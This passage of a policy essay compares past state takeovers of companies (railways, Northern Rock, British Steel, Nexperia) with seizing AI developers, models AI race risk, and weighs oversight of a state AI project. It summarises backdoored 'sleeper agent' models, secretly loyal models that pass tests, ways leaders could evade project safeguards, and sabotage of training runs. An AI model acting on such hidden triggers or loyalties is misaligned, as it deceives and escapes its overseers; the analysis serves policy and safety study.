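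The law had no expiry date, and Jingye and the government did not agree on a sale. The state took ownership of British Steel on 16 July 2026, 15 months after taking control. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said this would protect skilled jobs and a vital national capability, according to BusinessGreen's *Government officially brings British Steel into public ownership* (2026). An independent evaluation is to decide whether Jingye gets any compensation. Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026).

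The state is now expanding the business. SteelOrbis' *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe* describes British Steel's purchase of a neighbouring steelworks that stopped production in 2024. Bell, still interim chief executive, said the deal would also remove an obstacle to redeveloping British Steel's own site. The purchase has little to do with keeping two furnaces running, and it would make a quick return to private ownership harder.

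### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household electronics. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and has factories in Europe and Asia. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019.

In *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, an official timeline for parliament, the Dutch economics minister, Karremans (2025), writes that his ministry received the first reports about Nexperia on 18 September 2025. According to these reports, Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled outside the Nexperia group. Karremans writes that there were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites once Zhang had moved enough. Wingtech rejects the allegations.

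The minister decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued an order on the 30th under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order could last no more than a year. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, says the ministry kept the order secret until others disclosed it on 12 October.

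The order gave the minister a veto, but a court changed who ran the company. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to investigate the company's management. The court provisionally suspended Zhang the next day. After a hearing it appointed an extra director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. The government says the two proceedings were legally separate, although the state joined the court case to explain its order.

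The minister also denied that the United States had influenced him. But American officials had warned in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The day before the Dutch order, the United States had published a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms such as Wingtech.

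### How the dispute reached car factories

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers, each of which holds many chips, in Germany and Britain. It then sends them to Asia, where workers cut them up and package and test the chips. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, before the dispute.

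China responded on 4 October, four days after the Dutch order, by requiring an export licence for products leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. Exports remained legal with a licence, but applications took a long time and companies did not know whether they would get one. Finished chips stayed in China while carmakers used up their stocks. A missing part worth a few cents can stop a car from leaving the factory, and carmakers have to test a substitute before relying on it. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico in late October.

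The company's internal conflict then interrupted supplies going into China. Nexperia's head office suspended wafer deliveries to the Dongguan plant in late October, saying that local managers had not kept to their payment terms. Even if China had granted every licence, the plant would eventually have run out of wafers to package.

The minister had expected that China might retaliate. In written answers to MPs, he said that he had considered various scenarios and written the order so that it would not interrupt normal production or exports (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). This protected customers from disruption by the order, but he had no power over a Chinese export office.

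Relief came largely from a deal between the United States and China. On 1 November the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on resuming Nexperia's exports, and China began to grant exemptions. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, after 50 days. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands presented the suspension as a constructive step in response to China's goodwill.

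In a second letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken gave two further reasons: Nexperia no longer showed signs of moving its technology out, and the court's measures remained in force. The company still had to tell the minister if it moved equipment or knowledge between sites. The ministry also insisted that the order had never been a takeover. That is true of ownership and daily management, but a minister who can reverse a company's decisions has a good deal of control over it.

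### Nexperia at the end of 2026

Chip supplies have improved, but the company has split. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It also found that the split between the Chinese business and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto. By October the head office had received no substantive response to its requests for its Chinese subsidiaries' financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

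The Chinese business says it has found other sources of wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports what its top executive said at a product launch in Shanghai in August. He said the business had begun mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its European supply. This is the company's own account, published in a newspaper that supports its government. If it is broadly right, the intervention kept factories in Europe but also sped up the growth of an independent competitor in China. The Dutch government would answer that Zhang Xuezheng was already building one with Nexperia's technology.

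Courts in the two countries have issued conflicting orders. On 2 November a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to use that ruling to block such sales or the search for a long-term solution. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could total €300 million.

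Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China. A manager who sells a patent with the Dutch court's permission could therefore be penalized in China.

Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Dutch court's appointees are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the appointees proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and give up control of the others, which it calls expropriation. The appointees deny planning to divide the company. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and Zhang, and that Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion.

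The minister's order would have reached its one-year limit on 30 September 2026, but the court's measures have no fixed end date and have now lasted more than a year. An advocate-general, a lawyer who gives independent advice to the Dutch Supreme Court, has recommended that five of the Enterprise Chamber's rulings stand (Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*).

### The six cases side by side

The first table compares how control began. "Time to control" runs from the government's announcement or decision to the date it could give orders.

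| Case | Trigger | Time to control | Legal instrument | Who ran the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917 | Freight jam in wartime | 2 days | Wartime transport law of 1916 | Treasury secretary, mostly through company managers |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | War and a threatened strike | 10 days | Resolution of Congress | Postmaster general, mostly through company managers |
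| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Fear of a German bomb | Nothing to take over; about 3 years to a bomb | Wartime powers and contracts | The army, through contractors |
| Northern Rock, 2008 | Bank run and no acceptable buyer | 5 days | New law, passed in 3 days | New chairman, existing staff |
| British Steel, 2025 | Owner preparing to close furnaces | Same day as the law | New law, passed in 1 day | Existing managers, under ministers' directions |
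| Nexperia, 2025 | Suspected transfer of technology abroad | 5 days for the veto | Goods Availability Act; company law for the court's measures | Existing executives and a court-appointed director |

The second table shows what control cost and how it ended.

| Case | Public cost | Result | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | More than $1 billion | Traffic recovered; wages and charges rose | Returned after 26 months |
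| US telephones and telegraphs | About $13 million | Service continued at higher prices | Returned after 12 months |
| Manhattan Project | About $2 billion by the end of 1945 | A bomb, whose design a spy passed on | Passed to another state agency |
| Northern Rock | About £2 billion, as estimated in 2012 | Savers protected; shareholders got nothing | Healthy part sold after almost 4 years |
| British Steel | More than £200 million by the end of 2025; compensation undecided | Furnaces kept running | Became state ownership after 15 months |
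| Nexperia | No purchase price; lawsuits continue | European production kept; company split | Veto suspended after 50 days; court control continues |

Governments gained control within days of deciding to act. They took far longer to reach that decision, while traffic jammed for months or ministers looked for a buyer. The two British governments could rely on a parliamentary majority to pass a new law almost overnight. An American president could not count on that if opponents controlled Congress.

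### Managers, ownership and deadlines

All five takeovers relied on people who already worked for the company. Governments replaced leaders who resisted or had failed, but they had nobody else who could run a railway or a blast furnace. This was easier at Nexperia because its other directors had asked the court to act against Zhang, and its chief operating officer and chief legal officer stayed to run the company. A government that removed a popular chief executive from an AI developer might instead face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

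Governments seldom had to own a company to control it. The railways, the telephone companies and Nexperia kept their shareholders, as did British Steel for the first 15 months of state control. The British state bought or took shares in businesses it was already supporting when it could not find them an acceptable private owner. This suggests that a government would be more likely to end up owning a bankrupt AI developer than one it had seized to stop a dangerous experiment.

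Control usually outlasted the events that justified it. The railway and telephone takeovers ended within their legal limits, but Congress had tied those limits to a peace treaty rather than the end of the fighting. The British laws set no date for returning the companies. The Dutch order ended early, under pressure from a foreign government and from customers who had run out of chips. Six famous cases are a small sample, and it may be missing short, trouble-free takeovers that fewer people remember. Still, the cases give little reason to expect a government to hand back an AI developer promptly unless the law names a date.

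### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Nobody can copy a railway or carry a blast furnace out of the country, so both stay in place even if an owner protests or a manager resigns. But the weights of a large model may take up only a few terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send three terabytes abroad in about 40 minutes. The Dutch minister took 12 days from the first report to his order, which was quick for a government but far too slow to stop a thief who already had access to the files.

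The railways are a better comparison for compute than for an AI developer. Like railways, data centres are large, fixed and useful to several companies, and a wartime government could pool them much as McAdoo pooled freight cars. It would need far less cooperation from the people who design the models, although it would still need technicians to run the machines. Pooling could also run into the same problem as the priority labels of 1917. If every agency can claim the same chips under the Defense Production Act, somebody still has to decide which claim comes first.

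Telephone users in 1918 often had no other company to switch to, so they paid Burleson's higher charges. A seized AI developer could lose many of its customers to competitors, along with the revenue it uses to pay for computing.

The governments in all five takeovers wanted the company to keep producing. British ministers had to buy coal for furnaces that were already burning, and the workforce wanted them to succeed. In some AI emergencies, the government would instead want to stop the company's main work, which would give staff less reason to stay and leave the company with less income to pay them. British Steel is therefore a reasonable model for rescuing an essential AI service, but it offers little guidance on shutting down a dangerous one.

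Nexperia is the closest precedent for taking over an AI developer, because the state was trying to keep knowledge from leaving and much of the business lay beyond its reach. But Nexperia's European operations supplied the wafers and its Dongguan plant packaged the chips, so each side needed the other and had a reason to negotiate. An AI developer's foreign data centre with a full copy of the weights could serve customers without head office. If the host government ordered it to keep running, Washington could not recall the current model, though it could withhold the next one.

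## Would a single state project slow the AI race?

Supporters of merging the United States' frontier AI developers into one state project think the project could be careful, because no American rival could overtake it. Critics think it would alarm China and make the race between the two countries more dangerous. China responded within four days to the Dutch order against Nexperia, which makes only simple, cheap chips, so the United States should expect a response to a merger as well.

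### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

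A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With *n* teams, each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d/µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s × e*, where *e* is the enmity, so the cut gains the team *d × s × e/µ*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only adds *d* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its payoff by *d/n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals this loss, at *s = µ/(e × n)*. The risk of disaster is therefore *1 − µ/(e × n)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *e × n*.

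With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk. A larger µ makes skill more important relative to cutting corners, which lowers the risk.

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to catch up. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

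| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they found one exception. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team then seldom wins.

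An American merger might reduce five teams, four American and one Chinese, to two. If nothing else changed, the risk in the first row would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. But enmity would probably change too. A company may not mind much if another American company succeeds, whereas a government might see the other country's success as a military defeat. Five teams with an enmity of 0.3 run a risk of 33 per cent, and two teams with an enmity of 1 run a risk of 50 per cent, so in this example the merger makes a disaster more likely. Going from five teams to two no longer reduces the risk once enmity rises by a factor of two and a half. The model gives all teams the same enmity, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

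The model also leaves out theft and sabotage, and it assumes that full precautions remove all danger. A real project with no competitor could take every precaution its researchers knew of and still lose control of its AI.

### How large is the lead?

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means 40 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project also relies on the idea that a larger lead allows more safety, though he doesn't use the mathematics.

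Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

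A two-year lead would also let the project be more cautious. It could delay its work for six months at a critical point to check that it still controlled its systems, or give much of its compute to safety research. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would allow neither. Private companies could slow down too, but they would have to agree to do it together. Once the United States was certain to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on its own AI work.

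This argument depends most on the size of the lead, which Aschenbrenner did not take for granted. He thought China might build the largest computing clusters faster than the United States, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected America's main advantage to be better algorithms, which within a few years could be as useful as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

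The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best private ones. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead could be longer. But a project with only a four-month lead could not pause for six months and stay ahead.

### Can one project keep its secrets?

A country also loses its lead if its rival can copy the work. Aschenbrenner says someone could pass on the key ideas behind a leading model in a one-hour call. In *Situational Awareness*, he treats security alone as sufficient reason for a government project, because he doubts that a private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. A government project could also monitor its researchers constantly.

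In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought is less confident that a merger would prevent theft by China. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the separate companies, spies would have more people and buildings to target. Forethought thinks the government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. It expects a merger to be more useful against less capable thieves than against China, which could respond by trying harder.

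Public ownership would not make the hardware trustworthy either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with parts from existing suppliers could bring hidden Chinese sabotage tools into its data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Security is therefore a good reason for the government to help protect AI developers, but a weaker reason to merge them.

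### Would China steal, attack or hold back?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose if two assumptions used to justify the race are both true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

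On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. If Chinese spies could steal the work, the United States would gain little or no lead. If they could not, China would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited.

The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not notice how far the project had advanced, or believed it could win the race. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to hurry. Hiding the project would be very difficult because of the electricity, chips and researchers it would need. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spend time on safety.

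This reasoning is strong, but it treats China as either aware or unaware of AGI's importance. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese leaders had not yet grasped it but soon would. An American government that agreed with him could try to build a lead before they did. That would be risky, since a vast state project might itself alert them.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute the common view that each country will race whatever the other does. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

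Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth *10p* on average, and racing is worth *2p + (1 − p)*, or *1 + p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one-ninth (about 11 per cent). An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

The result depends on giving a country that races alone a payoff of only 2. A government that expected to win and keep control of its AI might value this outcome at 12, and would then race whatever the other country did. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because the race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its AI, or the few people in charge of it could end democracy at home. They argue that a loss of control becomes more likely if AI improves fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

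In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to turn to sabotage before they consider war. China could first spy on an American project, then use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run without anyone noticing. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. America could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could postpone superintelligence.

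They conclude this because they think no government could hide or protect such a project. Satellites would easily find a guarded compound in the desert. Building the data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

A rival would also have to know when a project had become dangerous enough to sabotage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections that separate ordinary AI services from attempts at superintelligence. They also want countries to build large data centres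 far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of Chinese sabotage might slow the race with or without a state project, because China would have much the same reason to sabotage a private company that was close to superintelligence. Merging the companies into one state project would make the target easier to identify, and perhaps easier to disable if the project put most of its computers in one place.

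China may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they urged the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, an American state project meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing. President Trump, whom they quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", already talks as if the race had begun.

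After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. These measures make it less likely that an American project would surprise Chinese leaders. They are weaker evidence that those leaders would accept limits, because neither measure restricts training or allows inspections.

Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that a country could secretly break it and gain a decisive lead within months. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation, gives too little thought to a pause and is too confident that AGI would not lead to nuclear war.

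### One project or several?

Forethought points out that an American project that moved faster at first could slow the race later. If it combined the West's compute and pulled further ahead of China, it would have more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the project. China could also combine its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

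The effect on the lead therefore depends on how much China would speed up. Forethought guesses that China would respond strongly enough to intensify the race, but it has no measurements to support this and admits it could be wrong. A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment, even with a long lead.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give to a few people. It considers the overall effects on speed and security too uncertain to decide the question.

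Competition between American companies can also improve safety, because they examine one another's models and may publish safety research to look more responsible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to admit outside evaluators, but this did not commit either to a slower schedule. This is so far weak evidence that private rivals can slow down together.

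The government could slow AI companies down without merging them. Forethought suggests that companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. If they all had to meet the same conditions, a careful company would be less likely to fall behind a reckless one. Another possibility is a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares its models with several companies that adapt and sell them. Neither arrangement would restrain a Chinese developer, but China would probably find a system of approvals less threatening than a secret national project, and so would have less reason to speed up in response.

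## Who would hold a state or non-profit developer to account?

Forethought's main worry about a single Western project was the power it would give to a few people. Rulers normally depend on many others, such as soldiers, officials and telephone companies, to carry out their orders. Any of them can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist, which discourages unlawful orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with sole control of very capable AI could do without many of these people.

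### When fewer people can refuse

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten groups, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. If AI takes over the work of eight groups and always obeys, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real groups watch one another before they decide, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of a refusal falls.

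One of the three risk factors identified in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A soldier has a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, but an AI system refuses only if its developer has trained it to. The leader would not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

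Another risk factor is secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer could train a model to pass every test and work normally, but help that person take power when a chance arose. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Simple forms of such hidden behaviour are already possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

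The last risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might have the only model that could plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer systems or design weapons better than any human expert. They could use it for months before anyone outside knew it existed. Merging all developers into one state project would increase this danger, since no outsider would have a comparable model to help notice or resist what they were doing.

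A company's chief executive could exploit all three. But at a state project, the people who control the model may also command the police and the army. On the other hand, a government, unlike a company, has to face elections. No AI system can replace an army yet, so the argument rests on a forecast, but legislators could restrain such a project much more easily before it had that power than afterwards.

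Existing government systems provide a little evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) rates two as the most centralised of those it compares: IJOP, a police data platform in China's Xinjiang region, and Sfera, the face-recognition system in Moscow's metro. Fewer institutions can veto a centralised system, and leaders can more easily capture the bodies that oversee it. But courts in China and Russia were weak before either system existed, so the comparison can't show that centralisation weakened them. The most fragmented system, a network of number-plate cameras run by the company Flock Safety in the United States, has its own risks.

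### Secrecy and political direction

A state developer could escape scrutiny without anyone planning a coup. Officials would classify much of a frontier project to protect it from foreign spies, which would also hide it from most legislators, judges and reporters. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died on board. The air force had said that releasing the report would endanger military secrets. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment.

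Secrecy can also prevent a court from deciding whether a programme is legal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government would monitor them. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls under a different law. A secret court had approved this since 2006. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorise it, and Congress ended the programme. The ordinary checks worked, but only after a leak for which the government charged Snowden with crimes.

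Politicians might also dictate a public model's answers. American law is supposed to protect the journalists of Voice of America, a state-funded broadcaster, from political interference. In 2020 the politically appointed head of its parent agency scrapped the regulation that spelled out this protection, and a judge ordered him to stop interfering. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency cut to the minimum the law requires, and the agency put nearly all of the broadcaster's staff on leave.

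Users of a slanted public model would have little recourse in American courts, which generally let the government choose what to say when it speaks for itself. A public developer could publish the model's instructions and every change to them, but this would not reveal a slant that came from the training data.

### Who supervises a non-profit's board?

A non-profit doesn't control an army, as a government does, but it answers to fewer people. It has no voters or ordinary shareholders who could replace its directors. Many boards choose their own successors, as Anthropic's Trust does, so a board that drifts from its purpose can keep appointing people who share its views.

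In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for holding non-profits to account. They can demand records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove directors. California also lets a director sue over a breach of charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director could continue such a case after losing her seat on the board. Most members of the public would need the attorney general's permission to sue.

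These powers protect a charity's purpose and money. They seldom help against an honest but reckless decision, because courts usually defer to directors who act in good faith and inform themselves. An attorney general challenging a model's release would also need people who understood the model. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices across the country, which has more than a million charities.

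A non-profit's charter could let universities, a legislature or another outside body appoint some directors, and could limit how long they serve. Founders have little reason to give up control in this way, but a government that supplied a non-profit with money or compute could make these terms a condition of its support.

### Safeguards inside a state project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a project under the US government's direct control. She designed them mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, and does not cover concentration of power. The table's last column therefore describes how a leader who wanted to use the model for personal ends might get around each safeguard.

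| Safety feature | What it would prevent | How a leader could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation: regular reports, urgent alerts and protected dissent | Leaders learning of a dangerous ability too late | Give the work to a small team that files no reports |
| Pause protocols: any engineer can halt a training run for a short time | Staff waiting for permission while a danger grows | Overrule the pause, or use a model that has finished training |
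| Board oversight: experts must approve new models and uses | Managers approving their own work | Appoint allies, or call a political use "strategy", which is outside the board's remit |
| Audit and risk monitoring by separate teams | Hidden rule-breaking and optimistic estimates of risk | Dismiss the auditors or restrict their access |
| Geopolitics division: tracks rivals and plans for crises, including an internal coup | Rushing because of a mistaken belief about China | Exaggerate a foreign threat to justify secrecy |
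| Verification project: develops ways to check a treaty | An arms race that continues because nobody can check compliance | Misuse a model that the treaty permits |
| Automated research plan: limits on AI researchers' authority and speed | AI work outrunning human review | Grant exceptions in the name of the race |

The board is the strongest of these. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it binding authority, with a supermajority vote required before the project trains or uses a more powerful model. One of her examples is the safety board for American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Her other example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes binding rules, but in June 2025 President Trump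 dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a reason.

Her channel for dissent would let a representative argue an engineer's case so the engineer could stay anonymous. A federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has said it is "untested" whether existing law protects people who use such channels. The law for contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

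The limit on automated research may protect against a seizure of power as well as accidents. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Engineers can report or pause only what they know about, so if a project gave most of its work to AI, few people could use the other safeguards.

### Checks from outside

Legislators can cut a project's budget and question its leaders, which could stop a misuse they know about. But officials may brief only a few legislators or mislead the rest. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence falsely told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A legislature would therefore need its own AI experts, with security clearances and the right to test the model. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence.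 An administration can resist a subpoena in court for months, so a judge with clearance should be able to rule within days.

Independent inspectors could find unauthorised uses that nobody had reported to the legislature, but a president can try to remove the inspectors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also block the department's inspector general from investigating some sensitive operations, although the inspector general must then report this to Congress.

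*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access and the power to stop certain training runs, releases and uses of agents. It judges the supervisor's independence by who can dismiss them and who pays their pension. In a state project the government could do both, so the legislature should set the supervisor's budget and have to approve any dismissal. Even an independent supervisor may hesitate to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had warned about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

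The same paper proposes that every consequential decision be recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided and include any challenge to the decision, and the public would get a summary. In a military project, officials could classify the contents of the record but not its existence. This would make it harder to run a programme for which nobody was responsible. A leader could still give an order orally, or record only a harmless part of it, such as an upgrade to a database. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea.

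Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A secretly loyal model would then control only part of the government, and officials could use one company's model to check another's. The benefit disappears if all the suppliers build on the same model, or if the government keeps only suppliers that never object.

The value of an expiry date on emergency powers depends on who can renew them. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The surveillance power behind the phone-records programme needed a vote of Congress to continue, and it lapsed in March 2020 when the two houses could not agree. A law on AI emergencies should also require the legislature to vote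 on any renewal. It should require the government to delete its copies of the weights when the powers expire, because expiry alone would not remove them.

### An order to watch the whole country

A head of government might order officials to use a frontier model to read citizens' messages, match them with location data and list people likely to protest. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch roughly 16 million people. A government with a capable model and access to the data might need far fewer staff.

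At a private company, the chief executive or the board could refuse a government order, and engineers could resign or alert the press, but the government would probably look for another supplier. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance, and that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. If each of eight suppliers independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a surveillance order, the chance that at least one accepted would be 83 per cent. Having several suppliers protects against a disloyal model, but it makes any one company's refusal less effective.

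A company's refusal makes the order more likely to become public, which gives courts and legislators a chance to act. But the company might never learn of the order if its model ran on a closed government network. A model trained to refuse such work could then be the last obstacle, but officials may treat its refusals as a defect. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

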